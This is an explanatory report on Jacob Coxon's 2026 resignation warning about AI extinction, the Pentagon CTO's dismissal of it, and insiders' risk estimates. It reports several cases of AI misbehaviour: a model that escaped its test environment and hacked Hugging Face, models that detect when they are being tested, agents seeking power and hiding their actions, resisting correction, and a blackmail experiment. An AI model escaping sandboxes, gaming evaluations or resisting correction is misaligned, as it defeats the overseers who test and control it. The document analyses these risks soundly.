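# The Pentagon technology chief's dismissal of Jacob Coxon's AI extinction warning, September 2026

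## Who Jacob Coxon and Emil Michael are, and what happened from 8 to 10 September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. He wrote on the social platform X that day that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), brought up the post at a defense industry conference in Washington. He called this way of thinking a "doom loop" and attributed it to fear of data centers and of change. Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its AI, and the two sides were in court at the time.

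Coxon had left Anthropic before Michael spoke, and he had not been on a safety team there or at OpenAI, his previous employer. Readers of the headlines could easily miss both facts. Constantin (2026) calls him a former researcher in her first sentence, correcting her article's headline, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report by Courtney McBride, calls him an Anthropic engineer in the first paragraph and an "ex-Anthropic engineer" in the second.

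### The three days, and the weekend before

- Sunday 6 September. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, published a blog post in favor of a coordinated industry slowdown and government intervention. Amrith Ramkumar mentions it in the Wall Street Journal's first report on Coxon, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.
- Tuesday 8 September. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Later the same day, as The South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) recounts, Coxon announced his resignation. He first told colleagues on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that he feared human extinction without global coordination. Then he posted his reasons from a park bench in San Francisco, to an account with fewer than a hundred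 followers. That night two Anthropic employees who were staying at the company agreed with him in public, one of them Evan Hubinger, a leader of its alignment research.
- Wednesday 9 September. Coxon gave interviews to Axios and TIME. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said that he shared Coxon's concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, and neither did Coxon, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.
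- Thursday 10 September. Michael gave his reply at the conference and afterwards took questions from reporters, mostly about the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Constantin's article went online shortly after midday Washington time, so less than two days had passed since Coxon's first post.

Some accounts date the posts to 9 September because of time zones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) places them "late Tuesday", while the copies TechSpot (2026) displayed are dated Wednesday. In September, midnight Universal Time is 5 p.m. in San Francisco, and The South First, an Indian outlet, published its story on Wednesday morning, when it was still Tuesday night in California.

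TIME counted more than 90 million views of the posts in under 24 hours, Axios more than 115 million on Wednesday, and Bloomberg more than 150 million by the time it reported Michael's reply. Huamani writes that the posts reached over 100 million people overnight, which is probably an overstatement, since one person can account for several views. Gizmodo found the size of the reaction baffling and pointed out that Coxon had revealed no secrets and had admitted as much. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", which Axios put in a headline, and says he only said publicly what researchers already say in private.

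### Jacob Coxon

Most of what is public about Coxon's life comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, which the Hindustan Times carried on 17 September as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). A staff article at ChinaTechNews.com, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), retells it at length. Coxon was 27 when he resigned. The son of a professor of medieval German literature, he went to school in Oxford, where he came across *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten human existence. He won silver in 2016 and bronze in 2017 for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. Three of his teammates also joined AI companies. One, Joe Benton, quit Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 with a public warning of his own.

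Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and was graduating in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that convinced many people that more data alone could make AI much more capable. He remembers it as the "wow" moment. Before working in AI, he tried commodity trading, applying statistical models to energy prices. He also became involved with London's rationalists, a loose community that prizes strict logical reasoning and had been discussing the dangers of AI for years. He therefore knew the case for AI as a threat to humanity long before 2026, and before he went to work in the field.

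Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field, and stayed. He specialized in pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, often along with images and code. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve similar predictions. The resulting model has broad knowledge and skill but doesn't behave reliably, so other teams train it further. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Journal that "Jacob is building the brain," while someone else teaches the brain how to behave. According to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), Coxon was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best-known models.

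This background sets Coxon apart from most of the prominent researchers who have left AI companies with a warning, many of whom worked on safety. Harry Booth makes this point in his interview for TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which the newspaper The Bhutanese reprinted. When Booth asked whether he regretted spending three years making models more capable, Coxon answered "Definitely", adding that the world had looked very different when he started. His background also limits his authority somewhat, because he can speak first-hand about how fast models improve and what colleagues say to each other, but research on keeping models under control was never his job.

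He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. The Journal profile dates the move to May and TechSpot to July. May is much more likely, because Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and calculations based on his shares also fit that date. He has compared the two companies in several interviews, drawing on nearly three years at OpenAI and one summer at Anthropic. He told WIRED, for instance, that Anthropic is by far the more responsible, a remark that eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* repeats.

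In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. Coxon took his worries to his bosses. He considered switching to safety work but decided against it because even that, he said, "felt like being complicit in the race".

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs, and he left two months short, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He offered this as proof that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, which could well lose value if the industry slowed down as he asks.

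### Emil Michael

Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, a job that also makes him its chief technology officer. The transcript of a December 2025 press session, Defense Writers Group's *Emil Michael, Undersecretary of War for Research & Engineering Chief Technology Officer* (2025), shows the moderator introducing him with both titles. He came to the Pentagon from business. As a senior executive at the ride-hailing company Uber, he became known as an aggressive dealmaker while the company was in disputes with governments over its expansion. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) notes that he was on the government's side in the Anthropic dispute.

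Michael's most relevant responsibility here is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to advance its work on AI and find military uses for new technology. The head of the office reported to the deputy secretary of defense, Stephen Feinberg, until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed the office under Michael, who ranks below Feinberg. Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* calls the move a demotion and cites reports that the office had lost about 60% of its staff. Some analysts expected AI to get less attention within a larger bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the change had made AI more prominent and let his people work faster. Mapes answers to Michael and would have found it hard to say otherwise, but Michael's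 account of his own time supports him. In September 2025, Michael said he was spending at least a third of his time, and maybe half, on rethinking how the Pentagon deploys AI.

Michael has also consolidated several of the Pentagon's innovation organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit, arguing that their duties overlapped and nobody knew who was in charge of what. He shortened the official list of critical technology areas from 14 to six. AI stayed on it, alongside quantum technology, hypersonics, directed energy, biomanufacturing and contested logistics (keeping forces supplied under attack).

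Michael's stated aim was to put "an AI capability on every desktop", which in the Pentagon means 3 million desktops. In September 2025 he gave himself six to nine months to do it. He had in mind uses in intelligence, warfighting and the ordinary office work of any large company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then assigned Michael's AI office seven projects in his AI strategy of January 2026. One of them, GenAI.mil, offers generative AI tools to Pentagon personnel. It started with Google's Gemini model, for data that is sensitive but not classified, and Mapes expected to add further models for every level of classification. Projects closer to combat include Swarm Forge, which concerns teams of people and machines, and Agent Network, which is meant to put AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, into the systems commanders use to direct their forces.

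All these powers concern what the US military develops and uses. Michael's office does not regulate AI companies or decide how powerful a model Anthropic or OpenAI may train. The Pentagon can influence such companies as a very large customer and, in Anthropic's case, through a formal finding that the company is a supply chain risk. Michael spoke on 10 September as the official responsible for getting AI into use across the armed forces quickly, not as a safety regulator.

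### The basic concepts

Coxon's warning was about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a looser term for AI that can match or outperform people across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI had told reporters the week before Coxon resigned that its latest model amounted to AGI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had greeted the model by saying "AGI has arrived".

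He expects the companies to take that step through self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the next round of research better or faster. Researchers often call this recursive self-improvement. The process may look ordinary, with a company using its best internal models to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, and needing its human staff for less and less of the work.

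Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Unchecked behavior is the hard part, because a model can behave well in a test and differently outside it. Coxon told Axios that models now recognize when someone is testing them, and that people who work with them see this daily.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In the Wall Street Journal's first report, Coxon said, roughly, that he feared systems that improve on their own could advance far enough to refuse commands. This danger differs from misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system obeys. It also differs from extinction, because people might lose control of a system for only an hour, or of one that can do little damage. Coxon's worst case requires a system that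 is both out of control and powerful enough to keep people from regaining control.

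## What Coxon warned of, step by step

Coxon set out his case on X in seven posts totaling about 340 words. He had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the first post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the second, he predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". The only evidence he offered was that everyone had watched the progress in these areas and that it was not slowing.

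In the third post, which made the thread famous, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit in private that they are afraid. He ended the post by claiming that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

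Coxon next addressed why anyone who believed this would go on building it, and gave a different answer for each company. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first despite the risk.

In the fifth post he called entering this "endgame" a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that anyone who tries to "speedrun" alignment (a gaming term for finishing a game as fast as possible) should have "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists. In the sixth he suggested pacing agreements between American labs and perhaps, to prevent a global race, a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last he asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start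 "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever scored well.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Coxon left some of the steps for his readers to fill in. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence, and they expect to get there through self-improvement.
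2. Superintelligent systems will be able to break into any computer, transform whole fields almost at once, and acquire power and resources.
3. Nobody understands such systems well enough to be sure what they will do.
4. Competition pushes the companies to cut corners on the checks that might catch a problem.
5. The people building the systems think they could cause human extinction within the decade.
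6. Private companies should therefore not take this gamble on their own authority.

Coxon did not include the step about cutting corners in the thread, but added it in an interview the next day. He only implied the lack of understanding, through his question about the RL run and his remark about speedrunning.

The conclusion is moral, so the argument also needs a moral premise. Coxon implied one with the phrase "gambling with our lives", namely that it is wrong to risk other people's lives without asking them. For anyone who accepts that premise, the argument works even if extinction is unlikely. Most people would object to a company that exposed everyone on Earth to a 1% chance of death, however good its intentions.

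As Coxon describes it, Anthropic reasons that if a less careful company is going to build the system anyway, a careful company that steps back leaves everyone in more danger. The disagreement is over whether stepping back, alone or together, would make things worse. Coxon argues that anyone who relies on this reasoning has to be very sure that no agreement is possible, and he thinks agreements between American labs are becoming easier to reach. He is less hopeful about the rest of the world, where the argument for racing is hardest to answer.

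Coxon did not say who should make the decision instead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* paraphrases him as saying that private companies should not make it alone. That is a fair reading, but his line about Slack is vaguer, and someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence could fully agree with it.

### His report of a belief, and his own claims

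In the most quoted sentence of the thread, Coxon says that the people building AI believe it is dangerous. That claim could be true even if AI were harmless. Other people can check it, and two of his colleagues backed him the same night. The builders know the systems well, so their belief would be some evidence of danger. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to take a job at a company like Anthropic, and nobody has experience of superintelligence.

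The sentence also can't apply to everyone who builds AI. In his next post, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. He told Booth that many more people there than at Anthropic had joined just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes.

When Coxon spoke for himself, he was less confident about the more serious consequences. He said without qualification that the systems "will soon be" superhuman. He told Booth that models escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted, but he gave only a "decent chance" that everything goes wrong. On CNN he said there was a "very real possibility" that self-improvement would happen in the next year or two. He cited his colleague Evan Hubinger's argument that there is a chance everyone could die in the phase this would begin.

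His comparison of AI with all other human activities is his boldest claim and has the least support. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objects that dangerous activities include a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal, and continuing to emit greenhouse gases. To rank AI above these, Coxon would need to compare how likely and how severe each disaster would be, and he compared neither in the thread. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Coxon could reply that nuclear war might leave survivors, but that would address only extinction, and he made his comparison in terms of "danger".

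The dates are easier to test. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. Insiders have predicted too early before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. One remembered anecdote proves little about 2026, when the models are far stronger, but it is a reason not to assume that people close to the work are good at predicting dates.

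### How the coverage changed his words

Many readers saw the warning in a headline, and headline writers tended to leave out whose belief Coxon was reporting. Fortune's headline on Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented the belief as Coxon's own claim. Communicate Online's headline, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI could ‘kill us all’ by decade’s end*, did the same, although the article attributes the belief correctly. The change matters because a reader who doubts one 27-year-old can dismiss his personal claim, but would have to ask others in the profession to check his report of what they think.

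Some reports also changed the timing. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes the post accurately, but the words in the headline's quotation marks are not Coxon's. Coxon's timeframe was the end of the decade, about four years away at most in September 2026. The ten-year period comes from Hubinger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) combined their warnings with that of a third researcher, Samuel Marks, and gave the timeframe as "this decade", though Marks had written of "the next few years".

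i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* most clearly changes "could" to "will". Its headline has Coxon announcing that the scenario in which everyone dies "is coming soon". In the CNN interview the article describes, he said the phase of self-improvement was coming soon and carried a chance of death. The article also calls him a safety researcher, which he never was.

Other outlets softened his warning. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life", a much milder claim than that it could kill everyone. Her "some" is arguably more accurate than Coxon's wording, given what he says about OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer led with models that could become too powerful to control, which is close to the part of the case that Coxon actually argues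 for. The title of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) is wrong about Anthropic, because Coxon's complaint was that people there understand the risks and carry on.

### What he added in interviews

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thinks a company under pressure to race will have to "cut corners" or skip some of its checks. According to eWeek, he also told WIRED that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners now.

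This is hard to reconcile at first with "Neither company is acting responsibly". The two are consistent only if joining the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company runs it, which seems to be what he means. That makes his charge less dramatic than it sounded on 8 September. It also means Anthropic can't refute him by pointing to its good conduct, because he has already acknowledged it.

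His remark to Axios that models can detect when someone is testing them supports the argument more strongly. Developers rely heavily on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and if models can detect them, good results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

He also told Axios that at times there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. Fear of rivals is central to the case for racing, so if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how reckless their rivals are, they have less reason to race and more reason to try for an agreement. But Coxon had been at the company for four months, and his description of its atmosphere doesn't show that the fears are wrong, least of all those about China.

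The talk of "crunch time" and an "endgame" is evidence of the same kind. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and he told the Journal that both expressions had become common inside the labs. They show that some people there expect a decisive period soon. Start-up employees facing an ordinary product deadline might use similar language, though presumably without referring to humanity.

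### What his equity says about his motives

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which counters the suspicion that he was promoting the company's technology to profit when it went public. Someone with that plan would have stayed two more months, until the shares were his. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably already owned their stock. Forlini sharply criticizes the thread but counts the forfeited shares in Coxon's favor. Axios did not report the shares' value, so it is unclear how much he gave up.

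Coxon's warning could raise or lower the value of the OpenAI equity he kept, so it would be rash to infer a motive from his holding it. A slowdown might cost him money, but he stands to gain if, as skeptics of these warnings argue, frightening talk makes AI companies look powerful and therefore more valuable.

Coxon could also have motives other than money. He told WIRED that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency agency, and he now has more choices than he had a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. On 10 September, the broadcaster Megyn Kelly had him respond to claims of a political motive and to questions about a connection with Bernie Sanders's AI legislation, according to her site's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). Almost anyone who speaks in public could be motivated by fame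 or politics, and neither motive would make the warning false.

Coxon's forfeited shares do not clear the executives, who still own theirs and are the main targets of the accusation that AI companies sell themselves by scaring people. Coxon defends the executives separately, saying they are more frightened in private than they let on. He said on television, in an excerpt published in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, that they are "completely genuine when they are begging to be regulated". If he is right about the private conversations, the executives are understating their fear rather than exaggerating it for marketing, but the evidence for those conversations is mostly his word.

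### The objection that he never explains how

Coxon did not explain in any of the seven posts how AI would kill everyone. Forlini, who published the main criticism of the thread in Fortune on 10 September, complained instead that it was vague and lacked proof. She wanted screenshots, emails, the names of leaders who should step down, or a project that someone could shut down. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that he had exposed no "specific company wrongdoing". The same day, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the message wasn't new either.

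Coxon has a decent reply to the demand for documents. He does not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, so there is no breach to document. Forlini also overstates her case when she writes that he doesn't say what to do. He named pacing agreements and a possible ban, although he didn't work out the details of either. Her demand is fair when applied to his factual claim about what executives say in private, which messages or names could have supported. He may have left them out to protect former colleagues, but the claim is weaker without them.

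The missing mechanism is a more serious gap, because it is hard to judge whether something "could" happen without some idea of how. Coxon did name some means on CNN, though a critic who had read only the thread could not have known that. According to i24NEWS's summary of the interview, he described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons. He said the main danger would come after a period of self-improvement, and that today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree.

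He has said less about why an AI system would do this. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book Coxon found at school, gives the usual answer. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a capable system with badly chosen goals may gather power and resist correction without hating anyone. Coxon's line about systems that "acquire real power and resources" seems to draw on this idea. The idea gives a reason to expect conflict with people, but not to expect that it would end in extinction.

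He could also reply that it is unreasonable to demand a detailed plan. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, and people facing a superintelligence would be in the same position. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the missing plan that there is no danger. But everyone knows that the rules of chess allow checkmate, while part of the dispute here is whether the physical world allows even a very intelligent system to kill every human being.

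Extinction is a demanding standard. A team from the research institute RAND examined how AI could cause it, and one member explains in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Breaching infrastructure, the first of Coxon's two examples, falls well short of that by itself. Biological weapons come closer, but an AI system would still have to get them made and spread, reach people in remote places, and overcome survivors' efforts to protect themselves. Coxon's sketch covers none of this. It is enough to support his objection to gambling with other people's lives, which needs only a real possibility of extinction, but not to judge whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

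## Whether people at the AI companies hold the belief Coxon reported

Within two days of Coxon's posts, some of the people building AI had said publicly whether they hold the belief he attributed to them. Some researchers clearly hold it, especially at Anthropic. It is much less clear how common the belief is among their colleagues, or how many of them agree with Coxon's date.

### What current and former staff wrote

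Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's best-known post, going by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, which The Next Web points out is his personal estimate, not a company forecast. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than expected.

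Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, came closest to repeating Coxon's claim about the profession as a whole. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. Including other outcomes makes his claim broader than Coxon's and easier to accept. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, which fits Coxon's account of executives who are afraid in private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behavior.

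Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg lists Benton among Anthropic's safety researchers, but he had already left the company. He is also an old Olympiad teammate of Coxon's, so he is hardly an independent witness. Two others extend the claim to Google DeepMind, where Coxon never worked. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called the belief "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Neither Wang nor Turner gave a date.

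Paul Christiano gave the most detailed statement, although he was explaining a new job. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined the foundation's safety and security committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

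Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says AI could take over AI research entirely in anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He thinks the field could make more algorithmic progress within six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die".

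Christiano estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. These are not estimates of extinction, and "most people" does not mean everyone.

### Doubts inside the labs, and what the companies said

Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was less sure than Hubinger. He didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction", but he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need a lot of luck to avoid every bad outcome. Someone at a frontier lab can therefore be alarmed without holding the belief Coxon described. Wolfe's reply also fits Coxon's contrast between the two companies, but one person's view is weak evidence for it.

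*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) presents Michael, not anyone at a lab, as the main opponent of Coxon's warning. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. But he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two labs plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

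Anthropic had issued no corporate response when The Next Web reported on Hubinger's post. OpenAI came nearest to stating an official view when it announced Christiano's appointment. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that capabilities had advanced very rapidly and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. His statement was far milder than the one Christiano published.

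Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in 2025, when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, unless "really badly" was itself a milder phrase chosen for that reason. Coxon's claim has a little support in the discussion under Christiano's statement, where commenters note that Christiano had softened his writing because he was now a director.

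### What Hubinger's 10% implies for 2030

Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, while Coxon's ends in December 2030 at the latest, about 4.3 years after the posts. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years means a 90% chance of surviving them. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of surviving the first 4.3 years would be 0.9 raised to the power of 0.43, or about 96%, which leaves a roughly 4% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", so this figure is a minimum under that assumption.

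But Hubinger would not spread the risk evenly. He considers present models a low risk and expects the danger to come from superintelligence, so his estimate of the risk by 2030 depends on when superintelligence arrives. Nearly the whole 10% would fall before Coxon's deadline if it arrived in 2028 and most of the danger came in the following two years, but almost none would if it arrived in 2033. Hubinger said self-improvement was happening faster than expected, which suggests an earlier arrival, but he gave no date. His figure therefore neither confirms nor refutes "by the end of the decade", though he did support that date by writing that Coxon was correct.

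Christiano's estimates spread the risk unevenly over time. They rise from 4% after one year to 15% after three, which implies an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. The three years end in September 2029, within Coxon's decade, so his estimates are better evidence on timing than Hubinger's, although they are for loss of control.

None of these percentages comes from counting past cases, because there are none. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo piece, compares assigning them to late-night talk in a college dormitory and asks where the numbers come from. Christiano largely concedes the point. He offers his figures as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, without a precise model. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the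 public hears it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. The uncertainty is a reason to ignore the difference between 8% and 12%, but not to treat the number as zero.

### How far the volunteers speak for everyone else

Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Turner and Christiano have all worked on safety. People tend to choose that work because they already take the danger seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence about the views of engineers who build products or, like Coxon, do pretraining. Marshall also writes that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they imagine the extinction would come, a doubt Marcus shares. If that is right, these insiders may be reliable on how fast AI is improving but unreliable on whether, say, an engineered disease could kill everybody.

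People who disagreed also had little reason to speak up. Hubinger's post had 40 million views by the time Zeteo copied it, and an Anthropic engineer who found it foolish would have gained little by contradicting a senior colleague in front of that audience. Critics of the companies have other reasons to stay quiet. Christiano confirmed in the comments that he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which restricted what former staff could say against the company, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. Because both groups have reasons to stay quiet, silence is poor evidence for or against the belief Coxon reported.

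The replies were not independent of each other, either. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, but it can make agreement look wider than it is. It probably explains why so many researchers spoke up in the same week, but not why they held the belief, since Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years.

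A survey avoids some of these problems because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which polled machine learning researchers, a much wider population than the staff of frontier labs. It asked about extinction as well as what AI would be able to do. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When respondents were asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10%.

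Nolan notes that 10% is close to Hubinger's number, but Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while the survey questions, as Nolan describes them, had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction. The question about disaster through loss of control also got a higher figure than the question about AI disaster of any kind, even though the broader category includes the narrower one and so can't be less likely. This suggests that the wording affected people's answers a good deal.

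Even so, the survey suggests that the belief is not peculiar to Anthropic, since researchers with no connection to the company gave extinction or something similar a serious chance four years before Coxon resigned. But the survey can't establish what lab staff thought in September 2026, after years of rapid progress. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees signed a letter asking for ways to pace AI development. They are a larger group than the volunteers on X, but a person could sign the letter without expecting extinction. A better test of Coxon's claim would be an anonymous poll of a random sample of employees at each company, with separate questions about extinction and loss of control by 2030.

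### The charge that the fear is marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Critics argue that frightening talk raises valuations and invites regulation that would favor the leading companies.

The best reply is that the belief is older than the companies. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on AI safety, was publishing papers by 2008 on how superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded later, and the people who joined them had often already read such arguments, as Coxon had at school. The belief was therefore not invented to sell shares in 2026, although a company can still profit from a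 belief that its staff hold sincerely.

Hubinger's post would also be odd as advertising, since he told investors and customers that his employer had no plan for controlling the AI it was racing to build. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo reasonably asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company went public, though Coxon did give up his equity. Axios reporters said they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and heard them grow more worried, which at least shows that the fear did not begin with one viral thread.

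However, some of Anthropic's safety work was meant partly to persuade. A member of its alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of an experiment involving blackmail by an AI model was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The remark is a good reason to look closely at how Anthropic designs its most dramatic experiments, but it is not evidence of insincerity, because people who believe in a danger also have good reason to demonstrate it vividly.

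The companies' share prospectuses are a better guide to their official position than posts on X, because lawyers check prospectuses closely, knowing that investors can sue over misleading statements. US rules require a company to disclose its risks to investors before going public, and Nolan suggests that these may include existential risks.

### Newport's objection to staff who keep building

Cal Newport believes the researchers mean what they say, and he considers that worse than if their warnings were marketing. In his view, they say they are building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't keep from going off by accident, and they have no interest in stopping. He suspects they have a quasi-religious faith in technology and says the companies are acting "outside market interest". This conflicts with the charge that the same people are faking their fear for money.

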